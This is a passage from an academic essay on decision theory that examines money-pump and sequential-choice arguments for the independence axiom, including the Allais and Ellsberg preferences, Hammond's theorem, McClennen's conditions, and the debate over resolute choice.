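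The argument also assumes transitivity and completeness. Without completeness, the agent might be unable to compare ApC with BpC. The first step uses a dominance principle, on which a lottery becomes worse if one of its possible prizes is replaced by a soured version that the agent likes less. Gustafsson argues that even a risk-averse agent should accept this principle, because the replacement never makes a bad result less likely, and that no compelling violation of independence conflicts with it.

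That is plausible, but the principle is the strong form restricted to a prospect and its souring. It would rule out Cancelling Utility Theory without any pump if the neutral outcome were a souring of the good one. The need for completeness is a further weakness. Gustafsson doubted in his 2020 article that an argument of this type could establish completeness. His book offers one, but it depends on the rule of caution, so the case for the strong form does too.

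On a stronger version of independence, X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ. This version also forbids an agent to be indifferent between A and B while preferring one mixture to the other. Gustafsson derives it in much the same way, with the extra premise that an agent always prefers a prospect to its souring.

### The Allais and Ellsberg preferences

The best-known objections to independence come from two sets of preferences that many people have and consider reasonable. Maurice Allais published the first in 1953, with prizes in francs. In Gustafsson's version the lotteries are:

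| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L₂ | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L₃ | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L₄ | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L₁ to L₂ and L₄ to L₃. The 89% column is the same for both lotteries within each pair, and the pairs differ only in that this column contains $1M in the first and nothing in the second. *On The Independence Axiom* defends these preferences by arguing that L₁ has a floor, which a person gives up by choosing L₂, whereas neither L₃ nor L₄ has one.

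The weights used above can also produce these preferences. In rank-dependent utility, a theory that John Quiggin proposed in 1982, the agent weights the chance of getting at least a given prize. If $1M has a utility of 1, the agent has these preferences when $5M has a utility between about 1.05 and 1.27. The agent in the coin-toss example does not have them, because it gives even $3M a utility of 2 and so would accept the 1% risk in L₂.

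The Allais preferences do not by themselves violate either the weak or the strong form, because they do not determine how the person compares $1M for sure with a 10/11 chance of $5M, the options left in each pair when the 89% column is removed. A person who prefers either option violates both forms, and a person who is indifferent violates the "if and only if" version. The Allais preferences do directly violate what Gustafsson calls Independence for Constant Outcomes, which forbids a preference from reversing when one shared component replaces another.

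The pump against them goes back to Howard Raiffa, who published a related argument in 1968. Suppose that a fair coin gives the person L₂ or L₃. If it is L₂, they may pay a small fee to exchange it for L₁, and if it is L₃, they may pay the fee to exchange it for L₄. They would pay in both cases. But before the coin toss, an even chance of L₂ or L₃ amounts to this:

- a 5% chance of $5M;
- a 50% chance of $1M;
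- a 45% chance of nothing.

An even chance of L₁ or L₄ gives the same probabilities, so the person pays the fee for nothing. Gustafsson's 2020 article treats a tree like this as a money pump, but his book does not, because the trades leave the person better off in some states.

The book's Constant-Outcomes Money Pump adds a first offer. Before the coin toss, the person may pay $1,000 to avoid any further dealings with the exploiter. They foresee that otherwise they would make an exchange whichever way the coin landed, and would end up with the same probabilities as before but $2,000 poorer. They prefer to lose $1,000, so they pay at once, although they could have declined every offer for free. This time the loss occurs in every state.

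The new premise is that a person prefers one gamble to another if the second differs only in replacing each outcome of the first with an equally likely souring of that outcome. People who defend the Allais preferences can accept this. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger dominance principle. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers critics of how risk-weighted expected utility theory handles the Allais preferences and Dutch books.

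Daniel Ellsberg's preferences concern a ball drawn at random from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black, but would rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called such behaviour deliberate and orderly, and held that we cannot infer meaningful probabilities from it.

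The same pump applies. If the coin lands heads, the person holds the bet on red or yellow and may exchange it for the bet on black or yellow. If it lands tails, they hold the bet on black and may exchange it for the bet on red. Without any exchange, a red or yellow ball wins on heads and a black ball wins on tails, so they have an even chance of $100 whatever the colour. Exchanging in both cases gives them the same chance, less the fees. Raiffa had already used a coin this way in 1961. He argued that someone who dislikes betting on either colour from an urn of unknown composition can let a coin choose the colour and so have an even chance of winning. The person must then stand by the result, even though they again hold a bet on the unknown urn after the toss.

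Gustafsson fits Ellsberg's case into his notation by letting p be the unknown probability that the ball is red or black. This may beg the question against people who, according to Ellsberg, do not act on any such probability.

### Ambiguity aversion without probabilities

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) avoid this difficulty by stating their assumptions only in terms of preferences. They describe a patient who must choose between three procedures, each of which will either cure the patient completely or kill them at once. Doctors know that one procedure has a 50% chance of success. The other two are new, and all anyone knows is that exactly one of them would work. A patient who prefers the familiar procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse.

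Elga and Gustafsson's general argument compares a clear proposition with an ambiguous one. Suppose the clear proposition is that a fair coin lands heads, and the ambiguous one is that a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion is red. The agent prefers a $100 bet on heads to the same bet on red, and a $100 bet on tails to the same bet on black. Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and remain so when it learns something, that its ranking of outcomes does not change, and that it prefers any bet to a souring of that bet.

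They also assume Learning Elimination, the principle that an agent that has ruled out some states compares bets only by their results in the remaining states. If someone learns that the winning number in a 500-number lottery is 5 or 18, what the tickets would have paid on other numbers should no longer matter. Learning Elimination differs from independence and from Leonard Savage's related sure-thing principle, which constrains preferences before anything is learned. Several theories that permit ambiguity aversion are compatible with Learning Elimination.

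The first step is to show that the agent's preference will reverse. Suppose a referee looks at the coin and the ball and says only whether they match. Heads matches red, and tails matches black.

- If they match, the bets on heads and red pay the same, and so do the bets on tails and black. The agent is indifferent within each pair.
- If they do not match, the bet on heads pays the same as the bet on black, and the bet on tails the same as the bet on red. If the agent now finds red at least as good as heads, its first preference has gone. If it still prefers heads to red, it must also prefer black to tails, so its second preference has reversed.

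Either way, there is a pair of bets in which the agent prefers the coin bet beforehand but will find the urn bet at least as good whatever the referee reports. Suppose the pair is heads and red, and that the agent would pay more than $2 to have the bet on heads instead of the bet on red. It has already paid $1 and holds the bet on heads. The exploiter offers to leave it alone for another $1. If the agent declines, the referee reports, and the agent may then exchange its bet for the bet on red and get its first dollar back. It would accept after either report, because the bet on red is then at least as good and comes with a dollar. The agent therefore expects to end up with the bet on red if it declines. It would rather have the bet on heads, even after paying $2 in total, so it pays the second dollar. It could have kept the bet on heads without that payment by declining the offer and then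 refusing the exchange.

Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion needed stronger assumptions. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 result, for example, relies on a strong form of backward induction, in which the agent expects to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson need the agent to choose rationally only at nodes that it can reach without an irrational choice. This is enough because, as in the Upfront Money Pump, every move that backward induction recommends leaves the agent with no further choices. This argument still requires the agent to predict its own later choices. For agents that do not, Elga and Gustafsson give a variant built like the pump against the naive agent above.

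The result does not cover agents that avoid ambiguity only to break exact ties. Such agents would never pay even a small amount to avoid it, and Elga and Gustafsson do not count them as ambiguity-sensitive. The result also does not cover agents with incomplete preferences, for which Gustafsson's separate money pump for completeness is needed. For other ambiguity-averse agents, the result contradicts Ellsberg's claim that ambiguity-averse behaviour does not amount to "throwing away utility".

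An agent that could keep to a plan would do better. It could decline the exploiter's first offer, then exchange its bet if the coin and the ball match and keep it otherwise. If they match, the bet on red pays what the bet on heads would have paid, and the agent recovers its dollar. If they don't match, the agent keeps what it started with. This plan is never worse than declining every offer and is sometimes better, but if the referee reports a mismatch, the agent has to turn down an exchange it would then prefer to make.

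## Which conditions on sequential choice imply independence

An agent that violates independence runs into difficulty in a decision tree even when nobody charges it a fee. The economist Peter Hammond turned this observation into a theorem in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), deriving both a ranking of prospects and the independence axiom from rules for behaviour in decision trees. Anyone who wants to violate independence therefore has to reject one of those rules.

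### Hammond's theorem

*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) restates the result for trees in which every chance event has a known probability. Hammond imposes three axioms on a behaviour norm, which is a rule that picks out one or more acceptable moves at each choice node of each tree.

- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every finite decision tree whose end points are outcomes from some fixed set.
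- Consistency in continuation subtrees: if we cut a tree at a node and treat what follows as a decision problem in its own right, the norm permits the same moves there as in the full tree.
- Consequentialism: write F(T) for the set of prospects that the plans in tree T make available, and Φ(T) for those the agent can get by following the norm. If F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

Hammond's consequentialism is stronger than the idea that only consequences matter. It implies that the shape of a decision tree is irrelevant, so if two trees offer the same prospects, the prospects chosen must be the same in both, whatever the order of choices and chance events. Other writers on sequential choice use "consequentialism" for Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only what is still possible matters at a node. Hammond's system imposes this principle through the consistency axiom.

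Hammond uses the three axioms to derive a complete and transitive ranking of all prospects with finitely many outcomes. The norm always selects the highest-ranked prospects available, and the ranking satisfies the "if and only if" version of independence. Conversely, any ranking of this kind yields a norm that satisfies the axioms. Hammond adds a continuity axiom to derive expected utility. Without it, an agent could maximise the chance of its best outcome and consider the chance of the second best only to break ties, and no utility function represents that rule.

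The case of Mr. S. shows how the ranking comes about. Suppose the norm permits only A when he chooses between posts A and B, only B between B and C, and only C between C and A. When all three are on offer, it must permit at least one. Suppose it permits A. Let him first choose between taking B and going on, and then, if he goes on, between A and C. The same three posts are available, so by consequentialism the norm must still permit him to end up with A. But the later choice is a subtree, where the norm permits only C. So the norm cannot permit A, and similar trees rule out B and C.

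The proof of independence uses a tree with two stages.

```
chance node -- probability p ------> node 2 -- take X --> X
   |                                    |
   |                                    +---- take Y --> Y
   |
   +---------- probability 1 − p --> Z
```

1. The subtree at node 2 is a plain choice between X and Y. By consistency, the norm permits X at node 2 exactly when it permits X in a direct choice between the two.
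2. The plan of taking X has the prospect XpZ, and the plan of taking Y has YpZ. So the agent can get XpZ by following the norm exactly when the norm permits X over Y.
3. A second tree consists of a single choice between XpZ and YpZ, made before any chance event. It offers the same two prospects, so by consequentialism the norm permits XpZ there under the same condition.

Hence X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) presents the argument with a similar pair of trees. The agent with the $1M/$3M preferences cannot satisfy the axioms. Since it prefers $1M to a coin toss for $3M, it would also have to prefer a 2/3 chance of $1M to a 1/3 chance of $3M, and it does not.

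The theorem establishes completeness without the rule of caution that Gustafsson's pump needs, but only as a feature of behaviour. In a comment on *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, Grilo's (2026) summary of Hammond's paper, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that a complete ranking can represent the agent's behaviour even if the agent does not have one in mind when it deliberates. An agent that cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily behaves the same way as an agent that finds them equally good. The axioms still exclude someone who would take either an apple or an orange, and would still take either if the apple cost a penny. By the reasoning used for Mr. S., no norm for choosing among the free apple, the orange and the apple for a penny could fit those pairwise choices.

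The unrestricted domain is open to question too. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, points out that an outcome must specify everything the agent cares about, which may include the choices that led to it. If it does include them, the same outcome cannot appear at several points in a tree, although the proofs require it to. He suggests arguing first about an agent that cares only about money, since the trees make sense for such an agent, and then inferring that a general rule of choice should agree with expected utility theory in that case.

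### McClennen's conditions

The philosopher Edward McClennen took Hammond's principle apart to see what an agent could give up. In *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he argues that Hammond's framework closely matches one built from four conditions. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out their formal definitions, which come to this:

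- Simple reduction: where a single choice at the start settles everything the agent will do, a plan is acceptable exactly when its prospect is.
- Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, or NEC: a plan is acceptable when the agent must carry it out step by step exactly when it would be acceptable if the agent could settle the whole of it with one choice at the start.
- Dynamic consistency: at any node that an acceptable plan can reach, the acceptable ways to continue are exactly the continuations of plans that were acceptable at the start.
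- Separability: a way to continue from a node is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable in a new tree that began at that node and had no history.

The argument for independence uses each of the conditions. Take the tree above, with $1M as X, the coin toss as Y, $0 as Z and p = 2/3. In a new tree that offers only $1M or the coin toss, simple reduction requires the agent to take the $1M. Separability requires the same choice at node 2. By dynamic consistency, taking the $1M is then the only acceptable plan before the draw. By NEC, it is also the only acceptable plan in a single advance choice, so simple reduction requires the agent to choose a 2/3 chance of $1M over a 1/3 chance of $3M. But the agent prefers the 1/3 chance of $3M, so it must violate at least one of the conditions.

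### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

All three kinds of agent satisfy simple reduction, but they differ in which of the other conditions they violate. The difference shows when, before the draw, the exploiter offers to go away for $1,000.

| Agent | NEC | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Behaviour | Resulting prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps | gives up | keeps | declines, then swaps | 2/3 chance of $1M |
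| Sophisticated | gives up | keeps | keeps | pays at once | 1/3 chance of $3M, less $1,000 |
| Resolute | keeps | keeps | gives up | declines twice | 1/3 chance of $3M |

At node 1, each agent values the plan to decline twice at 0.69, the plan to pay at slightly less, and the plan to decline and then swap at 0.57. The naive agent, which McClennen calls myopic, plans to decline twice but swaps if the draw succeeds, so it carries out the plan it ranked last.

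The sophisticated agent pays because it foresees the swap. It violates NEC because it would have chosen to decline twice if it could have picked a whole plan at the start and had a machine carry it out. The resolute agent declines at node 1 and keeps the coin toss at node 2. It violates separability because it would take the $1M if offered the same choice with no earlier node.

A sophisticated agent that gives up NEC may also pay to avoid free information. Suppose it can choose between $1M and the coin toss either before the draw or afterwards, when it will know whether the draw has succeeded. The agent expects to take the $1M if it waits, so it would pay to choose before the draw. Lotito reports that the economist Mark Machina counted this aversion to free information among the undesirable results of sophisticated choice.

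Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2026 that a sophisticated agent can be money-pumped on the usual definition of a money pump, which the $1,000 payment meets. *On The Independence Axiom* had originally assumed that such an agent is safe because it never abandons a plan. The essay now carries a note that accepts Thornley's correction and describes sophisticated choice as exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

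The mistake may come from a narrower idea of a money pump. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses the term only when an agent pays a fee and returns to an earlier position. A sophisticated agent that pays at node 1 does not return to an earlier position, but it still loses money in every state.

Jaffray gives an example of such a loss that involves no exploiter. It uses Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. With the payments set at convenient amounts, an ambiguity-averse agent can do one of two things before a fair coin is tossed:

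- take $1 and a bet that pays $100 on heads and black or on tails and yellow;
- wait for the coin, and then choose between a bet on red and $2 with a bet on another colour, which is black after heads and yellow after tails. Each bet again pays $100.

The coin gives the combined bet a known 1/3 chance of winning. If the agent waits, it will face a bet on black or a bet on yellow, either with an unknown chance of winning. Suppose it would then give up more than $2 to bet on red instead. It predicts that waiting would leave it with a 1/3 chance of $100 and no extra money, so it takes the combined bet and the $1. If it had waited and taken the $2 however the coin landed, it would have held the same combined bet and been $1 richer in every outcome.

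These losses give an agent a reason to keep NEC, and the naive agent's losses in other trees give it a reason to keep dynamic consistency. Someone who accepts both reasons and still wants to violate independence must reject separability.

### Machina's objection

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objects that the standard argument assumes what it is meant to prove. According to Gul and Lantto, he regards the assumption about later nodes as a dynamic form of separability, which agents who violate independence reject from the start. Such an agent violates independence because what it would get in one event affects how it values a prize in another, yet the argument assumes that at node 2 it will choose as though the draw could never have failed.

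Machina proposes that the agent keep using its original ranking of whole prospects. At node 2 it would still count the 1/3 chance of failure, as a risk it has borne, and would compare a 2/3 chance of $1M (0.57) with a 1/3 chance of $3M (0.69). It therefore keeps the coin toss, as it planned. Lotito treats this as much the same as McClennen's resolute choice. But Machina's agent keeps the coin toss because it still ranks it higher at node 2, whereas McClennen's agent keeps it because it resolved to. Critics of resolute choice ask whether McClennen's agent acts against its own preferences.

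Machina is right that Hammond's theorem gives no reason to accept independence to someone who already rejects separability. But separability alone does not imply independence. Naive and sophisticated agents accept separability and still violate independence, and deriving independence also requires NEC and dynamic consistency. A person might therefore find separability convincing by itself and only later discover that, together with the other two conditions, it rules out some of their preferences.

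Hammond thinks his consistency axiom is almost tautological because, when the agent reaches a node, the subtree from there is the only decision problem it still has. If the norm prescribes something different for that subtree, the earlier prescription no longer applies. He allows that a past resolution might matter, but holds that the description of the consequences should then include whether the agent kept it.

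Lotito retells an example from Howard Raiffa that illustrates the same idea. A person draws a ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a prize Q, and a white ball gives them a choice between $1M and a 10/11 chance of $5M. At 8:55 they announce what they would choose after a white ball, at 9:00 they draw a white ball, and at 9:05 they choose. Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9:05 should depend on Q, and whether it should differ from the announcement at 8:55. Someone who answers no to both cannot have the Allais preferences, which favour the $1M when Q is $1M and the gamble when Q is nothing.

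I think the best case for separability would be too strong if it relied on feelings, because a person who has just missed out on a sure $1M may be more anxious to avoid a second disappointment.

Separability already allows for that, because the disappointment is part of the outcome and so changes the person's options. Suppose instead that no such feelings are involved, and that two agents with the same tastes and information can each choose between $1M and the coin toss. One reached this choice through the draw, and the other was offered it without any draw. On Machina's view, rationality may require them to choose differently, although they differ only in a possibility that neither can now affect. A defender of Machina can reply that the first agent is completing a gamble that it valued as a whole. This explains why the agent made the plan, but it is less clear why the agent should still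 care about the whole gamble once part of it can no longer happen.

Gul and Lantto show that even a much weaker principle than separability restricts the agent's preferences. If a plan leads to a prospect that was best at the start, and at a later node the agent can choose only among that prospect and others that were available at the start, their principle requires that choosing it still be acceptable. The rationale is that the agent has no reason to be disappointed, since the best prospect is still available, or elated, since no new prospect has appeared. Gul and Lantto prove that this principle is equivalent to betweenness for agents that are dynamically consistent, have continuous preferences and prefer better chances of more money. Under betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between two prospects is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

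The weights used for the $1M/$3M preferences violate betweenness in their rank-dependent form. An agent with these weights is indifferent between $1M for sure and a 56.6% chance of $3M, valuing each at 1, but it values a 50% chance of getting one or the other at only 0.98. So if it rejects separability, it must also reject the weaker principle, and it cannot defend rejecting the weaker principle by citing a risk that made it worse off.

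Rejecting separability also makes planning harder. If a chance event leads to one of twenty choice nodes with two options each, backward induction needs twenty comparisons. An agent whose choice at each node depends on the others may have to compare more than a million whole plans. Jaffray warns that such comparisons may be intractable even in medium-sized problems, and proposes procedures that limit the search.

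### Why expected utility maximisers need no resolve

An agent that maximises expected utility does not have to choose between these conditions. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of a chance event, and let Uⱼ(s) be the expected utility of following plan s after Eⱼ, with probabilities updated by Bayes' rule. The expected utility of the whole plan is then

U(s) = Σ P(Eⱼ)·Uⱼ(s).

Each Uⱼ(s) depends only on what the plan prescribes after Eⱼ. In an ordinary tree the probabilities P(Eⱼ) do not depend on those later choices, so the agent can improve its plan for one event without affecting the value of the rest. The best plan therefore consists of the best continuation after each event. Backward induction finds these continuations one node at a time, and, as Jaffray notes, this is the principle behind dynamic programming.

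Suppose that $0, $1M and $3M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.2. At node 2 the coin toss has an expected utility of 1.1 and the $1M has a utility of 1, so the agent keeps the coin toss. Before the draw, the agent also prefers the plan of keeping it, which has an expected utility of 2/3 × 1.1 ≈ 0.73, to the plan of swapping, which has 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67. If $3M had a utility of 1.8, the agent would prefer to swap at both points, and at exactly 2 it would be indifferent at both. Except when there are ties, naive, sophisticated and resolute agents with these preferences all make the same choices. This can fail if someone predicts the agent's choices and acts on the prediction, because the probability of an event can then depend on what the agent would do after a different event.

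## Resolute choice and the objections to it

An agent that violates transitivity or independence can avoid paying in the money pumps if it carries out its plans. Suppose that Mr. S. is resolute and, in the Upfront Money Pump, plans to refuse all three offers: to pay $25 to keep A, to trade it for B and to trade it for C. He turns down B at node 2 because he prefers A and expects to keep it. The plan conflicts with his preferences only at node 3, where he would rather have C, but he refuses it anyway and keeps A for free.

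It is less obvious why he would pick this plan, because for each of the three posts there is another that he prefers. Gustafsson describes a rule under which an agent with cyclic preferences may choose X unless it prefers some available Y both to X and to everything that it prefers X to. Mr. S. prefers A to A⁻ (A minus $25) and to B, the only option he ranks below A⁻. So the rule excludes A⁻ and permits the other three, and a resolute agent that follows it never plans to pay. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if something in it is worth choosing when all the options are available, and vicious if nothing is. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle would have no plan to adopt. McClennen avoids this difficulty by assuming that every set of options contains one worth choosing.

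In the $1M/$3M tree, the resolute agent declines both the $1,000 payment and the later swap, so it keeps its gamble without paying anything. But at node 2 it refuses a sure $1M that it would take if offered the same choice with no draw beforehand. If its utility is linear from $0 to $1M and from $1M to $3M, as before, it would value the coin toss at about $910,000 in a fresh choice. Yet even if it knew from the start that the exploiter would offer $1.4M, it would plan to refuse, because at node 1 it values a 2/3 chance of that sum less than a 1/3 chance of $3M. It has a one-in-three chance of turning down the sure money and then losing the toss.

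### Cooperation between present and later selves

In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen says his 1990 book aimed to make room in decision theory for agents that coordinate with their future selves. He thinks the arrangement has to be good for the agent at each point in time, rather than the earlier self simply giving orders. He calls this condition intrapersonal optimality. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, explains intrapersonal optimality as an improvement on sophisticated choice that leaves some of the agent's successive selves better off and none worse off.

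Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, illustrates McClennen's idea with Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut. In the example, numbers represent how much she values each result at the two times.

| | Keeps to the diet | Has her jaw wired | Abandons the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene now | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene later | 3 | 1 | 5 |

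If Irene now expects to abandon the diet, she will go to the dentist. Both now and later, she would do better by keeping to the diet without the wire. But once she has passed up the dentist, she could do better still by eating. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at having escaped the wire can keep her to her resolve. They may well do so, but if Irene cares about these feelings, her later value for keeping to the diet should already include them, and that value is still only 3.

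The $1M/$3M tree has the same structure. An agent without resolve pays $1,000 and holds the gamble less the fee, while a resolute agent holds the gamble for free, which it ranks higher both before and after the draw. After the draw, though, it would prefer the $1M to either. McClennen can show that both the earlier and later selves do better with the plan than without resolve, but he still has to explain why the later self should not take the further gain.

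David Gauthier tries to supply the explanation. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts a story from David Hume in which a farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each does better if they harvest together than alone. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about the neighbour, and will gain nothing by returning the favour. The farmer is also a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will work. If the farmer always does what will make his life go best from that moment on, he knows that he won't help, so he can't sincerely say that he will, and both men harvest alone.

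Gauthier concludes that someone who wants their life to go as well as possible should not derive every reason for acting directly from that aim. The farmer should compare whole courses of action, and the best one he can choose includes returning the help. An objector might suggest that the farmer treat the merits of the whole course as the stronger reason today and the burden of helping as the stronger reason when the time comes. Gauthier answers that a farmer who foresaw this change could not give the assurance today.

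As Thoma summarises the resulting test, an agent that has made an assurance or a resolution should follow through unless that would leave it worse off than if it had made none. The resolute agent passes this test at node 2, because it would have paid $1,000 had it made no resolution. Derek Parfit objects in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays for Gauthier, that it is not always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Gauthier concedes that, because people deliberate from different points in time, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will always make one's life go best.

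### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests whether a past plan can by itself give someone a reason to act. A billionaire offers a person $1M if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, which would make them very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay in the morning, and the person does not have to drink the toxin to keep the money. They may not use hypnosis or arrange a penalty for failing to drink. By the afternoon they will already have the money or not, so drinking will only make them ill. Kavka concluded that a person who sees this cannot form the intention, however much they want the $1M.

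By Gauthier's test, the person should drink. They would not have received the $1M without the intention, and the money is worth far more to them than avoiding a day's illness. If they accept that they should drink, they can form the intention and collect the money. But when the afternoon comes, their only reason to drink is that they planned to, and it is hard to see why that should outweigh a day of pain.

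This case differs from the money pumps because the billionaire rewards only the intention, so even at midnight the best result would be to intend to drink and then not do it. In the $1M/$3M tree, the plan that the agent ranks highest at node 1 includes keeping the coin toss. One can therefore decline the swap without being committed to drinking the toxin. Machina's agent, which continues to rank whole prospects, declines the swap but has no reason to drink, since having the money without the illness is better.

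McClennen's and Gauthier's agents don't have this way out if they keep to a plan simply because they adopted it. Planning is clearly useful in general, but that does not settle whether one should carry out a particular plan that is no longer attractive. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman defends norms of stability for plans but accepts that the practical benefits of being a planner do not fully explain the force of these norms in a particular case.

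### When preferences change

Thoma argues that neither Gauthier's nor McClennen's defence works in cases of temptation, where people most often recommend resolve. For example, someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television show and then go back to work, but after the first episode they will want to watch another.

- Before the break they rank one episode first, none second and two last.
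- After the first episode they rank two first, one second and none last.

A sophisticated viewer foresees this and watches nothing, although at both times they prefer one episode to none. By Gauthier's test, they should resolve to watch one and stop.

Thoma calls Gauthier's view a two-tier account because it judges methods of deliberation by how well they serve the agent, and individual actions by whether the best method recommends them. But if the agent's preferences are the standard, a change in preferences also changes which method is best. After the first episode, the viewer would prefer a method that lets them watch two. Gauthier later suggested that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in future, and could act on that more distant preference. Thoma replies that the viewer would prefer a method that makes an exception this once, and that the idea of serving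 one's own ends doesn't rule out such exceptions.

McClennen's appeal to cooperation between selves faces a dilemma. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the resolution. Thoma compares this with a farmer who takes a break from harvesting and returns to find that a neighbour has finished his field unasked. The neighbour may hope for something in return, but the farmer gave no assurance. If the selves are instead one agent whose preferences have changed, the new preferences seem to replace the old ones. If the neighbour had decided in the meantime that he would rather work alone, it would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping him.

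One might say that the viewer never really stopped wanting to get back to work. In that case, Thoma answers, they should stop after one episode because that is what they want, and neither defence of resolve is needed. The exception is when the person's desires fit several rankings equally well at any one time and at least one ranking fits them throughout. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), a shorter version of the argument, favours the view that temptation distorts a person's preferences and hides what they really want.

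Much of this criticism does not apply to money pumps. Mr. S. and the agent in the $1M/$3M tree have the same preferences throughout, so Gauthier can judge their methods of deliberation by a fixed standard. Thoma draws the same contrast between the viewer and the farmers, and accepts that resolve blocks the argument from the Allais preferences to independence. An agent that pays to avoid a later choice serves its own desire for money badly, but it can correct this by permanently changing its preferences or by keeping to its plan. The point about agreement still applies if the selves are treated as separate agents, since the self at node 2 did not help make the plan.

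### Jaffray's procedure

A resolute agent also has to be able to find a good plan and carry it out. Jaffray treats the agent at each node as a separate self with its own ranking of what is still possible. He doubts that the first self can dictate to all the others, so he looks for a weaker form of cooperation, meant to avoid dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another available plan gives at least as much whatever happens, and more in some event.

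1. Give each basic event a positive weight, as if it were a probability, and use backward induction to find the plan with the largest weighted sum of gains. No plan found in this way is dominated.
2. Repeat this with other sets of weights, and keep only the branches of the tree that the resulting plans use.
3. Work back from the last nodes. At each node, consider only those of the plans that include a continuation already chosen at a later node, and pick the best by the agent's real preferences at that point.

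Backward induction is reliable in the first step because a weighted sum satisfies separability even if the agent's real preferences do not. Jaffray also considers a simpler version, in which each self promises only to make moves that belong to at least one undominated plan. This stops the agent from paying to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But moves from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated plan, as they do in an example Jaffray constructs with eight events. The full procedure prevents this because the agent always chooses among complete undominated plans.

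The full procedure still does not guarantee the plan that the agent likes best at the start. In the $1M/$3M tree, paying at node 1 is dominated by declining twice, so the procedure removes it. But at node 2 the agent prefers the $1M, and declining first and then swapping is not dominated. The agent therefore avoids a sure loss but ends up with a 2/3 chance of $1M, which it ranked lowest at node 1, below even the plan to pay.

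The agent can carry out the plan it likes best only if a later self will accept less than it could get. Jaffray measures each self's willingness to do this by the largest drop in value it will tolerate. Keeping the coin toss requires a tolerance of at least 0.09, because the $1M has a value of 1 and the toss has a value of 0.91. If the selves tolerate too little, there may be no undominated plan that all of them accept, and Jaffray concedes that cooperation then fails. He points out that game theory would predict sophisticated choice from selves that do not cooperate. He expects more cooperation than this because the selves share some of their interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another.

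Rabinowicz sees this as a matter of self-control, which varies between people, can improve with training, and is easier over short periods. He thinks self-control is desirable but not required by rationality. He proposes "wise choice", in which the agent picks the best of the plans it would carry out if it adopted them. A wise chooser with enough self-control acts like a resolute agent, while one with very little may act like a sophisticated agent. If Rabinowicz is right, cyclic preferences alone do not force an agent to pay, since two agents with the same cycle may differ in which plans they can carry out. That contradicts the third premise of the money-pump argument, unless an agent's self-control makes no difference to what it may rationally do at the later node.

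### Acting against one's preferences

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice stops seeming plausible once its defenders say what makes the agent keep to its plan. The simplest answer is that the agent follows the plan even though it prefers not to. Mr. S. would then refuse C at node 3 while still preferring it to A. Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because the descriptions of the outcomes already cover everything Mr. S. cares about. If he prefers C all things considered, no further consideration could favour A.

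A defender can reply, with Gauthier, that A is better than the A⁻ the agent would have ended up with if it had no plan. Gustafsson answers that this comparison may have been a good reason to adopt the plan, but that at node 3 the alternative to A is C. His answer assumes that options no longer available do not matter, which is very close to Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a resolute agent rejects. The objection therefore cannot refute such an agent from premises the agent accepts. But the agent must still explain how an option it can no longer get could outweigh a preference that takes everything into account.

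Thoma gives a better reply by asking what the preference is for. Suppose an agent wants money and values gambles only as ways of getting it. The $1M and the coin toss may both be reasonable choices, because either could leave the agent with more money than the other. If the agent keeps the toss against its usual ranking, it does not act against any desire about outcomes. Thoma says the same about cyclic preferences when a person's desires allow more than one ranking. The reply would not help Mr. S. if his desires settled that C is better than A.

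### Revising one's preferences

McClennen's own answer, as Rabinowicz reports it, is that adopting a plan changes how the agent later sees its options. Once Mr. S. has resolved to keep A, he no longer prefers C at node 3, so he can refuse it without acting against his preferences. Gustafsson thinks this escape supports the money-pump argument. If an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid paying, he argues, the original ones still seem irrational. He therefore doesn't treat the finding that real people avoid being pumped repeatedly as an objection, since people who change their preferences to avoid it have, in his view, learned the lesson of the argument.

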